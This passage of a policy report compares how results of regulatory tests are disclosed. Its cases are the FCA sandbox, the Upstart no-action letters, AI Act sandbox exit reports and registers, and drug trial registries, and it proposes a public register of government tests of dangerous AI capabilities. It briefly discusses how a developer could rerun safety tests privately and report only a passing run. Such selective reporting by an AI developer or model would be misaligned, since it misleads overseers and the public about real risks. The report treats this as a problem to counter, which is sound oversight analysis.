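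The FCA could fix much of this by adding to the list whether each firm finished the test, stopped early or never started. Some firms might then stay away. Fahy's interviews suggest that the publicity of being selected attracts firms, but she didn't ask how they would feel about publishing a failure. She also found that firms were willing to show the FCA the inner workings of their products because they trusted it not to shut them down without good reason. Publishing how a test ended wouldn't reveal those workings, so it probably wouldn't damage that trust much.

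### Upstart: a test with public figures

An American case shows that a regulator can publish much more than the FCA does. Upstart is a lending platform that uses machine learning and information about applicants' education and jobs to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave it a "no-action letter", meaning that the CFPB's staff had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the law on discrimination in lending. In return, Upstart had to share information about its applications and decisions and the risks to consumers.

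The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (2019) reported Upstart's comparison of its own model with a hypothetical traditional one that used only ordinary credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average annual cost of the approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals were 23% to 29% higher in every group by race, ethnicity and sex. The model approved applicants with middling credit scores, from 620 to 660, about twice as often.

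These figures exist because the letter required Upstart to assess its model's real-world effects, and because the assessment compared the model with a specific alternative. The CFPB could publish them because Upstart agreed. It also helped that these averages reveal little about how the model works.

The figures have serious limits, most of which the CFPB acknowledged. Upstart did the analysis, and the CFPB didn't repeat it. The agency wrote that it was not endorsing the company, but on the day the figures came out, Upstart introduced them on its website with the words "According to the CFPB". Upstart was attributing its own numbers to a regulator, so publishing results doesn't necessarily solve the endorsement problem. Upstart's consent to publication is another weakness, because it is easy to agree to publish results this good, and this case doesn't show whether the company would have agreed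 to publish bad ones.

Independent testing later produced more mixed results. After an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, criticised lenders' use of education data, Upstart agreed with it and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor its lending model and report publicly. The last of the firm's four reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), summarises its findings on an earlier version of the model. The firm found no statistical evidence that the model used any single piece of information as a stand-in for race or sex. But it found significant disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants, and it identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced them and still served Upstart's business.

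This is consistent with the 2019 figures, because a model can approve more Black applicants than a traditional model does and still turn them down more often than other applicants. The CFPB had published results on the first comparison. The monitor investigated the second, with much better access to the model and data than an ordinary outsider has. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations. It refused one about how closely an alternative model must match the existing model's accuracy, and the parties never resolved that dispute.

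Upstart's second no-action letter from the CFPB, issued in 2020, required the company to tell the agency about significant changes to its model before making them. In April 2022, Upstart announced that it wanted to add a large number of new variables. The CFPB needed time to review them, and Upstart asked to end the letter instead. The agency agreed in June, and its order also addressed the risk of the public misreading the letter, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Banking Dive reported that the CFPB had by then decided to put less emphasis on no-action letters and its own sandbox, which it said had "proved to be ineffective".

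### What carries over to AI

The FCA's silence about harm is easier to defend because the regulator limits the harm in advance. A sandbox test has a maximum size, the people most at risk are customers who signed up, and a firm can often repay them. A customer who loses money will usually notice and will know which firm to complain to.

Dangerous AI capabilities can harm people who never enrolled in a test. Someone whose network is attacked with the help of an AI model has no refund to claim and may never learn that a model was involved. Once a model is on general release, an exit plan can stop further use of the developer's service, but it can't undo an attack. Even a test can reach people outside it, as AISI's test of Mythos 5 did in July 2026. Leaving harm out of a report is therefore a much more serious problem in AI testing than in the FCA's sandbox.

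Totals for a whole scheme are also less useful for AI than for fintech. An investor or a minister may want to know what share of 41 fintech tests succeeded, but defenders need to know what a particular model can do, and they can't learn that from an average across several models.

The Upstart case offers a better pattern for a headline result. An institute could choose the comparison before the test, such as one with the developer's previous model, and get the developer's consent to publish before anyone knows the result. It should also do the analysis itself or have someone independent repeat it. The result would have to name the exact model version, because Upstart changed its lending model before the monitor had finished analysing it, and AI developers also update their models often.

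The FCA's list of names is the easiest practice to copy. Two groups of researchers used it to check the agency's claims without seeing any confidential documents. Government testing of AI models still has no equivalent. But a list that showed only that a test had taken place would have the same flaw as the FCA's. A developer could advertise that the government had tested its model, and most customers would assume that the model had passed.

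## Exit reports and test registration under the EU AI Act

The FCA publishes the names of the firms in its sandbox but not how most of their tests went. The EU's AI Act requires a report on each sandbox project, including its results, but the firm can block its publication. The Act also makes firms register many real-world tests outside sandboxes, but the public can read those database entries only if the firm consents.

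### From sandbox plan to exit report

Article 57 of the Act governs sandbox tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the article as first adopted on its website, in *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*. The Act also requires the Commission to adopt detailed rules, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) is a draft of them. The draft contains only the preliminary views of Commission staff, so anything that depends on it may change.

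A hypothetical small firm makes software that ranks job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The firm applies to its national authority to join the sandbox, and the authority has three months to decide. Under the draft, the authority considers whether the firm has a regulatory problem that the sandbox could help with and how much other firms could learn from the answer. It also considers the public interest, the novelty of the system and whether the project is mature and economically viable. Small firms take part for free unless the project causes exceptional costs.

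The firm and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan. It sets out the aims, the end date, the legal requirements the project will cover and the safeguards, including a procedure for reporting serious incidents if the risks justify one. Applicants' CVs are personal data, so the data protection authority also takes part. The firm also marks anything in the plan that might be confidential.

During the test, the authority advises the firm on what the law requires and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the firm keeps to the plan and follows this advice in good faith, the authorities can't fine it for infringing the Act, but the firm remains liable for any damage to other people.

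Afterwards, if the firm asks, the authority gives it a "written proof" of the activities it carried out successfully. The authority must also give the firm the exit report. Under the draft, this report is due within two months, describes the main regulatory questions and how they were resolved, and records any serious incidents. The draft doesn't require any particular measurement, such as how often the software ranked a qualified applicant too low, so reports from two countries may be hard to compare.

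The firm can use both documents to help show that its system complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, which certify some products before sale, must take the documents "positively into account". Neither document certifies the system, and under the draft, leaving the sandbox doesn't count as approval to sell it.

A firm could advertise its written proof, which lists only successful activities, and not mention an exit report that records an incident. A customer could then easily miss the incident.

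### Who may read the exit report

| Record | Who receives it | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | The firm and the authority | Article 57 has no rule on publishing it |
| Written proof | The firm, on request | If the firm shows it |
| Exit report | The firm; the Commission and the AI Board if the firm agrees | If the firm and the authority both agree |
| Key findings from the exit report (draft rule) | Anyone, if the authority publishes them | If they contain nothing confidential |
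| Notice that the authority has suspended a test | The AI Office | Article 57 has no rule on publishing it |
| Annual report on the sandbox | The AI Office and the AI Board | Yes, at least as an abstract |

Article 57(8) contains both consent rules for the exit report. The rule for the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, is the more surprising, because the Commission needs the firm's permission even though it has a duty of confidentiality. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the Act's general approach as sharing sensitive information with narrower audiences under such a duty.

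Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of inspections, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out. It would therefore protect a trade secret in an exit report even if Article 57 didn't mention consent. The consent rule also lets the firm withhold the rest of the report, including a bad result that reveals no secret.

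Firms with good reports have more reason to agree to publication than firms with bad ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, must publish a list of sandboxes, but Article 57 doesn't require a list of the firms in them. If an authority doesn't publish a list of firms, a firm that withholds a bad report can look like one that never took part, as in Dye's model.

The draft would weaken the veto by letting the authority publish "key findings" from an exit report without asking the firm, as long as they contained nothing confidential. The authority could presume that information was open to disclosure unless the firm had marked it as confidential in the sandbox plan. The firm marks the plan before the test begins, when it can't yet know which results will embarrass it.

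A cautious firm could mark too much, though. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) warned that firms may claim even a system's basic functions as proprietary, which would obstruct the Act's transparency duties. The draft has no procedure for challenging such a claim. The authority can object mainly before it agrees to the plan, or when the firm asks to change it during the test.

The draft also leaves unclear how its publication rules relate to each other. One rule requires the authority to publish the whole exit report if the firm agrees, although Article 57(8) requires the authority's agreement too. The next rule allows the authority to publish key findings. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asked whether this second rule applies only when a firm has refused to publish its report. A firm might also argue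 that key findings are part of the exit report, and that Article 57(8) therefore lets it veto their publication too.

Annual reports don't depend on any firm's consent. Starting a year after a sandbox opens, the authority must report each year on the sandbox's results, best practices, incidents and lessons, and must put the reports "or abstracts thereof" online. The draft mentions only full reports, and the EDPS asked the Commission to remove the inconsistency. The difference matters because an abstract could leave out the incidents. If the authorities publish the reports in full, the public will learn something about harm during testing, which neither of the FCA's two reports covered.

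### When a test uncovers a serious risk

Suppose the recruitment software turns out to push older applicants down the list. Article 57(11) requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. Article 57 doesn't require anyone to inform the public.

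Article 78 leaves authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings intact, but it doesn't create a new duty to warn. The lack of such a duty matters most if other products have the same flaw. If several recruitment tools used the same underlying model, for instance, their developers would depend on the authority choosing to tell them or on an annual report that might come out months later.

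The draft is also vague about tests that end early. It requires authorities to tell the AI Office about a "termination", and the EDPS wanted it to specify that this includes temporary suspensions. The two-month deadline for the exit report runs from "completing participation", and the draft doesn't specify what happens to the report if the authority has stopped the project, even though stopped projects are the most likely to have produced unfavourable findings.

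### A register closed to the public

A firm can also test a high-risk system in the real world without joining a sandbox. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces the original rules:

- The firm sends a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the firm may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
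- It registers the test in an EU database and gets informed consent from the people involved, with an exception for some police tests.
- The test can last up to six months, and the firm can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- The firm reports serious incidents to the authority, and at the end it also reports the final outcomes.

The firm registers a test before it knows the result, so an authority can notice when a result is missing. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration* lists the five parts of an entry: an identification number, the names and contact details of those involved, a short description of the system, a summary of the testing plan, and whether the test has been suspended or terminated. None of these is for results, so a Commission official who looked up a test would have to ask the firm or the national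 authority for them.

The public usually can't look up a test's registration. The European Commission's *Article 71*, in its current text, gives only market surveillance authorities and the Commission access to these entries, unless the provider (the firm developing the system) agrees to make them public. The system resembles medicine's trial registries, except that those are open to the public. Tests of systems for policing, migration and border control are registered in a separate, secure section.

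The same database is mostly public for systems that firms register before putting them on the market. A journalist could therefore find a recruitment tool that is on sale, but not the test that preceded it or a tool its developer abandoned after a bad test. The systems the public can see are disproportionately those that did well enough to sell.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to allow more real-world testing. It extends Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, and a new Article 60a lets countries permit tests of AI in others, such as cars and aircraft. Article 60a now covers machinery too, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Countries that allow these tests must apply most of Article 60's conditions, including the duties to report incidents and final outcomes to the authority. But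 Article 60a's list of conditions omits the duty to register the test. Unless a country adds that duty to its own rules, the EU database may have no record that a test took place.

### Rules still in draft, and few sandboxes running

The amendment also gave countries another year to open a sandbox, until 2 August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas, the Council, which represents national governments, had wanted a deadline of December 2027. A country that opens its first sandbox on the last permitted day won't owe an annual report until August 2028.

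The high-risk rules that many firms would enter a sandbox to prepare for also have new start dates. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research Service (EPRS) timeline updated in October 2026, lists these as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The detailed rules on sandboxes were late too. The European Commission took comments on its draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes*, and had not adopted the rules by April, when Marcelin reviewed their progress. The July amendment then changed the deadline for opening sandboxes, so the one in the draft is out of date. It also requires the final rules to cover how countries and the EU divide the governance of sandboxes.

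In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five other countries were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not communicated any, according to the count that Marcelin cites. That count omits one of the 27 member states. The Spanish authority, AESIA, used its early experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act in December 2025. Such guidelines can pass on an authority's lessons to every firm without revealing how any of the 12 systems in the sandbox performed, so they are useful to developers but not to someone deciding whether to trust one of those systems.

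In December 2026, member states also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general, including those outside AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Commission had proposed the principles in September as a non-binding recommendation, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Under the agreed text, countries should keep the administrative burden low for firms and authorities. Because the text isn't binding, it can't change who may read an exit report under the AI Act.

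### Would publication keep firms away?

The argument for the veto starts from how little a firm gains by joining. The authorities won't fine it under the AI Act if it follows the plan, but it is protected from fines under other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave it guidance. Its exit report may speed up later checks but doesn't establish that the system complies. The FCA could waive some of its own rules for a test, whereas Article 57 only lets authorities use the discretion the law already gives them. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources can outweigh a sandbox's benefits. A firm already unsure whether to join could easily decide against it if a failed test might become public.

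However, regulatory learning is one of the Act's stated aims for sandboxes, and other firms and authorities can learn little from a report they can't read. The draft describes publishing results as "for the benefit of everyone". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells firms that sandbox lessons are available to all AI innovators. Authorities can share lessons through guidelines and annual reports, but they choose which ones to include.

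Sharing exit reports, at least among authorities, could also help show whether firms seek out lenient sandboxes. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, taking part in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. Marcelin warns that firms may therefore pick the least demanding sandbox. The Commission could look for signs of this by comparing exit reports, but it needs each firm's consent to read them, and a firm that chose a lenient sandbox has little reason to consent.

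So few sandboxes are running that there is little evidence of how many firms publication would deter. There is a stronger case for letting the Commission read every exit report than for publishing every report in full. The Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so a firm would lose little by letting it read the report. The firm's main reason to object would be that the Commission might act on what it found, which is a poor reason to let the firm withhold the report.

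The CFPB's agreement with Upstart, the American lender, also made publication depend on the firm's consent, but it produced figures worth publishing. An exit report could include everything the EU draft requires without containing a comparable figure. The EU draft is better on harm, because it requires exit reports to record serious incidents, while the CFPB's published figures covered approvals and prices.

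### Little reach into dangerous capabilities

AI Act sandboxes will probably reveal very little about dangerous capabilities. They mainly help firms work out whether a particular application complies with the Act. They also give priority to small firms, while the most capable models come from large developers. A recruitment tool that discriminates can do serious harm, but testing it for discrimination won't show whether the underlying model can break into computer networks.

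The Act also excludes research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they reach the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws). A developer that tests an unreleased model's hacking ability in its own laboratory therefore doesn't have to register the test under Article 60. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models don't depend on sandboxes.

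The AI Office could come closer to testing these capabilities. The 2026 amendment allows it to open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. These could include a large developer's chatbot. But the AI Office doesn't have to open a sandbox, and smaller firms would have priority there too. The amendment left the consent rules unchanged. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so on a literal reading the Commission would need the developer's permission to read a report its own office had written.

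## How drug trial registries expose missing results

The EU's register of real-world AI tests lists them before anyone knows the results, but outsiders usually can't read it. Medicine has had an open register based on the same principle since 2000. Anyone can see which drug trials are listed and which results are missing, and there is now enough evidence to judge how well this works.

### How a missing result shows up

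Suppose a company wants to test a new antidepressant. Before it enrols the first patient, it enters the trial in a public register. An entry in the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, includes the trial's purpose, design, locations and rules on who may take part, according to *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). The company also has to name its outcomes, the things it will measure. The primary outcome, which determines whether the trial counts as a success, might be the average change in patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks.

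A company must submit a summary of a trial's results within one year of primary completion, which is roughly when it takes the last measurement of the primary outcome. The National Library of Medicine then checks the summary's quality.

Because the entry came before the results, outsiders can catch two kinds of concealment. If the deadline passes and no results appear, anyone can see that the trial is overdue. If the company publishes an article that leads with a different outcome from the one it registered, readers can check the article against the register. For example, if the drug did nothing for depression but patients slept better, the article might present sleep as the main finding, and without the register the trial would look like a success.

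These checks don't require confidential access. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials with the sponsor's name and the number of days each is late. It also totals the fines the US government could have imposed.

ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the legal duty to report does not cover most of them. The law exempts studies that only observe patients, studies of behavioural treatments, early feasibility studies of medical devices, and phase 1 drug trials, which are usually the first small tests in people.

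### How registration became compulsory

An American law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, but companies were slow to use it until scandals broke out over hidden results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) reports that in 2004 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over suppressed trial results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Critics also accused Merck and Pfizer of withholding evidence that some of their painkillers raised the risk of heart disease.

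Medical journals acted before lawmakers did. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that, from 2005, its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The registration rate rose by 73% in five months of 2005 (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*). The editors had no legal powers, but companies and academics wanted to publish in their journals.

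In 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act made registration compulsory for many trials and required sponsors to post results. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* explains that the duty to post results applied only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already approved every product in the trial. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. In February 2020, a federal court ruled that the law also covers trials conducted between 2007 and 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

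### What the FDA knew and the journals left out

Antidepressants provide the clearest evidence of missing trial results, because the FDA's files on them are complete. A company seeking approval for a drug must send the FDA its plans before the trials begin. Afterwards it must report the results of all its phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the larger ones that test whether the drug works. The FDA therefore had a working register of trials long before the public did.

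In 2008 a team led by Erick Turner of Oregon Health & Science University compared 74 antidepressant trials in FDA files with the matching journal articles. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the full breakdown. Turner and colleagues later did the same for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| Drugs and FDA verdict | Trials | Published with the same verdict | Published as positive against the FDA's verdict | Not published |
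|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Older, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer, positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| Newer, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA's files held 74 trials of the older antidepressants, of which 38 (51%) were positive. Only 51 of the trials were published, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The published trials made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did. The unpublished trials had involved 3,449 of the 12,564 patients.

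This is publication bias, and it follows the same pattern as the cut-off calculation for silent firms, in which the hidden scores come from the bottom of the range. But unpublished trials explain only part of the gap. If companies had described the 51 published trials accurately, 73% would have appeared positive. The rise from 73% to 94% came from 11 trials that failed by the FDA's standard but were published as positive. A register that recorded only whether a trial had taken place would have missed those 11, so recording the planned outcome matters as much as recording that the trial exists.

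The FDA wasn't misled, since it had the plans and all the results, but that did little to help doctors who relied on journals. AISI's internal "preregistration" has the same limit, because outsiders can't see it.

### Did registration make reporting more honest?

Reporting improved for the newer antidepressants. Companies openly reported 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is Turner and colleagues' count of 4 in 37 trials; the earlier breakdown has 3 in 36.) The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05 standard deviations, and disappeared when the researchers included only doses the FDA had unambiguously approved.

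The paper's list of trials gives a registry number for 22 of the 30 newer ones, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. Companies openly reported six of the eight negative trials that had a number. They openly reported one of the seven negative trials that had no number and never published the other six.

We would expect this if registration worked, but the numbers are small, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone. One company's habits, or the dates of its trials, could explain most of the difference. Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major role, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting anyway.

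The two remaining negative trials with registry numbers show how a company can obscure negative results even when trials are registered. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit in the planned analysis. The published article pooled the trials, used a different method to account for patients who dropped out, and led with a significant result. It first reported the separate negative results on the fifth page of its results section. Articles can also mislead without changing any outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials, found five negative trials whose abstracts concluded that the treatment worked.

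Kaplan and Irvin found a bigger change in heart research when they studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

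Missing trials can't account for much of this, because nearly all trials of this size are published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many things and present the most successful one as the main result. They point out that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If those researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials might have counted as successes.

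The before-and-after comparison still doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an extra benefit. The institute also became more closely involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin discuss both possibilities but don't claim a cause. They did check whether later trials more often compared treatments with existing drugs, and found that about the same share used a placebo, 60% of earlier trials and 64% of later ones.

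Another weakness is that the study counts a trial as registered if it entered the register before publication, which could be years after the first patient enrolled. According to the start dates in the paper, 18 of the 25 later trials had funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many of them had probably chosen their main outcome before the register existed.

The earlier and later trials also measured different things. More than half of the earlier ones used outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can often change without saving lives. Most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or strokes. This can't be the whole explanation, because by a rough count from the paper's list, 14 of the earlier trials used deaths or major events as their main outcome, and half of those showed a benefit.

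The antidepressant studies are better evidence than the heart study that companies hid results, because the FDA's files show what the journals left out. None of these studies can measure how much of the later improvement came from registration.

### Deadlines that rarely lead to fines

Many sponsors still miss the American deadline. Nicholas DeVito, an Oxford researcher who worked on the public tracker, estimated in 2021 that around 70% of covered trials eventually report results but fewer than 40% do so within a year, according to Regulatory Focus' *Another drug firm faces potential fines*. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the register. On these figures, the share of trials that ever report has hardly changed in five years, but the two figures may not cover the same trials. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors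 and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) points out that the FDA didn't disclose which period it had examined.

On 30 March, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may not have broken any rule, because the FDA seems to have included trials with a valid certificate of delay and trials whose results were still going through quality checks, according to Citeline's *The FDA and trial results*.

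The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, so a sponsor whose results are a year late could in theory owe $3.65 million. In practice, the FDA sends a warning called a pre-notice and, if that fails, a formal notice of noncompliance. In *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, Wicks and Clissold (2026) counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. In July 2026, the official list of those eight notices, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov*, showed no fines for any of them.

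The FDA wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026). Its letter to Duchesnay concerns "potential noncompliance" over a trial of a nausea drug in pregnant adolescents, which suggests a warning rather than a formal finding. After a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

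A serious threat can get results filed quickly. Acceleron Pharma, which received the first formal notice in April 2021, hadn't answered the FDA's earlier messages. It filed its trial's negative results within a day of the notice.

People disagree about why sponsors don't report results. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who is responsible. Each explanation is probably right for some sponsors. But staff turnover should delay good and bad results alike, so it probably doesn't explain why the makers of the newer antidepressants published every positive trial but openly reported fewer than half of the negative ones.

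Where no law applies, reporting is often worse. In October 2020, 30 leading British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov that had been completed more than 13 months earlier and had no summary results there. Only four of those trials fell under the American law. In California, *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted summary results for 46%, although 81% had results somewhere, such as in a journal, within five years.

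A posted result can also be nearly useless. The French campaign group Formindep examined trials in the EU's register for which France was the responsible country, and its *CTIS legal violations in France* (2026) lists 17 with problems. Six had no scientific results, and nine had a results document that left out the number of participants or some of the primary outcomes. Such omissions are more likely when a rule requires "results" without specifying which figures to include.

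Still, anyone can count these failures. The FDA could calculate its 29.6% only because the register lists trials that have no results. Nobody outside government can calculate a similar figure for tests of AI models.

### How the register treats trade secrets

The American rules protect commercial secrets mainly by limiting or delaying the reporting of results. The exemptions for phase 1 trials and device feasibility studies cover the earliest stage of development, when disclosure would harm a company most. The 2007 law originally required results only for approved products. Companies can also file a certification to delay reporting while they seek approval for a new product, or ask the FDA for a waiver.

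A trial stays on the register even when its results are delayed. Competitors can still see that a company is testing a particular drug for a particular illness, which is valuable information, but they have to wait to find out whether the drug works. The reason for the delay also weakens once the drug is on sale, because doctors then need the results to decide whether to prescribe it.

A delay gives the company time and still lets outsiders see that a result is due. Under the consent rules in the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a firm can permanently keep the public from reading a test's registration or its exit report.

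### A register of AI capability tests

A government institute could run a similar register for its own tests of dangerous capabilities. In one respect it would have an easier job than the FDA, because it does the testing itself and so already has every result. AISI already does the paperwork for its internal preregistration, and it would have to make only a small part of that public. Here is one way to divide it:

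| Field | When the test starts | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and model | Developer's name, with a code number for an unreleased model | Exact version, once the model is on sale |
| Tester, start date and due date | Public | Public |
| Area tested | Broad heading, such as cyber attacks | Same heading |
| Main measure and threshold | Sealed, with a public fingerprint | Described in general terms |
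| Assumptions | Public in outline | Public, with any changes |
| Number of runs | Planned number | Actual number |
| Questions, prompts and attack methods | Sealed | Sealed until the institute retires the test |
| Result | – | Above the threshold, below it or undetermined |
| Harm during testing | – | Public |

The fingerprint in the fourth row lets an institute commit to a plan without showing it to anyone. A hash function, a standard piece of software, turns the document into a short string of characters. Changing even one word produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The institute publishes the string at the start. When it later reveals the plan, an auditor or the public can run the same software and check that the strings match. A match proves that the plan hasn't changed, but not that it was the only plan. An institute could file ten plans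 and reveal the most convenient one, so the register would have to number every plan and show how many remained sealed.

The row for assumptions follows *Declare and Justify (2024)*, which argues that effective regulation needs AI evaluators to make their assumptions explicit. A model's failure to break into a network suggests it is safe only if the testers got close to the best it can do, so readers should know if the testers had only two days and no specialist tools.

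The three possible results come from a proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Under the proposal, independent, federally funded research centres would test models against the government's classified standards and use these labels in their reports, which would also be classified. Publishing only the label would reveal little about the method, and "undetermined" is useful because testers would not have to call a weak test a pass.

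The division between public and sealed fields is also close to one the Cato Institute (2026) suggested in August for the White House's testing framework. The institute accepted secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyber attack, but saw no justification for hiding definitions and criteria.

### Where AI tests differ from drug trials

A drug trial needs patients, doctors and often years of work, so a company can't easily run 20 trials in secret and register only the one that succeeded. An automated AI test can take hours, so a developer could run it many times in private, then register a "new" test and report a run that passed. If a safeguard is so weak that it fails the test 19 times out of 20, a developer that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). *Preregister Experiments with AI Agents*, a presentation at the 2026 ICML machine-learning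 conference, warns of the same problem in experiments that use AI agents as participants. These experiments are cheap and can be set up in many ways, which makes it easy to search for a result and report only that one.

Registering each run would be impractical. For government tests, the best equivalent of enrolling the first patient is probably when a developer gives the institute access to a model. This is a single event, and both organisations know when it happened. The institute could create the registry entry that day and include every run that followed. This wouldn't cover tests a developer runs alone, since nobody else knows when they start.

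It is also unclear what would count as one trial of an AI model. A drug normally stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may supply several versions of a model, with and without safeguards, and update it during testing. An entry for every question would make the register too long to read, but a single entry for the whole model would let the institute hide an alarming cyber result in an average, much as the desvenlafaxine article pooled two failed trials. One entry for each broad area tested on each model supplied would avoid both problems, with separate results for the model with and without its safeguards.

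Publishing an AI test plan can spread dangerous information, a risk with no close counterpart in medicine. The plan might describe a promising way to misuse a model, whereas announcing that a drug trial will measure depression after eight weeks doesn't help anyone hurt people. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a blog post about a register for AI safety research, argues that leaving dangerous work out may not help. If the register covers a field well, a newcomer could find the dangerous ideas by looking for what is missing. The post's author acknowledges that this argument may prove too much, since it would count against any clear overview of a field.

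Broad headings reduce this risk, because everyone already knows that governments test models for hacking and biological weapons. A harder problem arises after the test, if the results are overdue. Due dates in medical registries are meant to make missing results look suspicious, but in an AI register, an attacker might learn from an overdue entry under "biological weapons" which model to try. According to the blog post, failing to publish after registration can itself reveal too much.

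An institute could hold every result for the same length of time before publishing it. If it published harmless results within a week and held alarming ones for six months, the delay would reveal which kind a result was. With a fixed period, outsiders would learn nothing from the delay, and the developer would have time to repair a weakness. Some weaknesses would take longer to repair, and an extension would then be a warning sign. The institute could make extensions less revealing by also extending a few harmless entries, but this would make the register harder to trust.

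AI also has no equivalent of the journal editors. Drug researchers registered their trials partly because leading journals wouldn't publish them otherwise, whereas an AI developer can put a system card on its own website. A large customer, such as a government department, could play some of the editors' role by asking for a registration number before it buys a model.

### What others have proposed

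Most published proposals would give information to governments rather than the public. *AI Model Registries (2024)* recommends national registries of the most capable models. Developers would report details such as a model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used in training, and possibly test results. This is meant to give governments about as much insight into AI as they have into other high-impact industries. An official could use a registry to see which models had no test results, but couldn't tell an untested model from one whose results were missing unless the registry also recorded when tests began.

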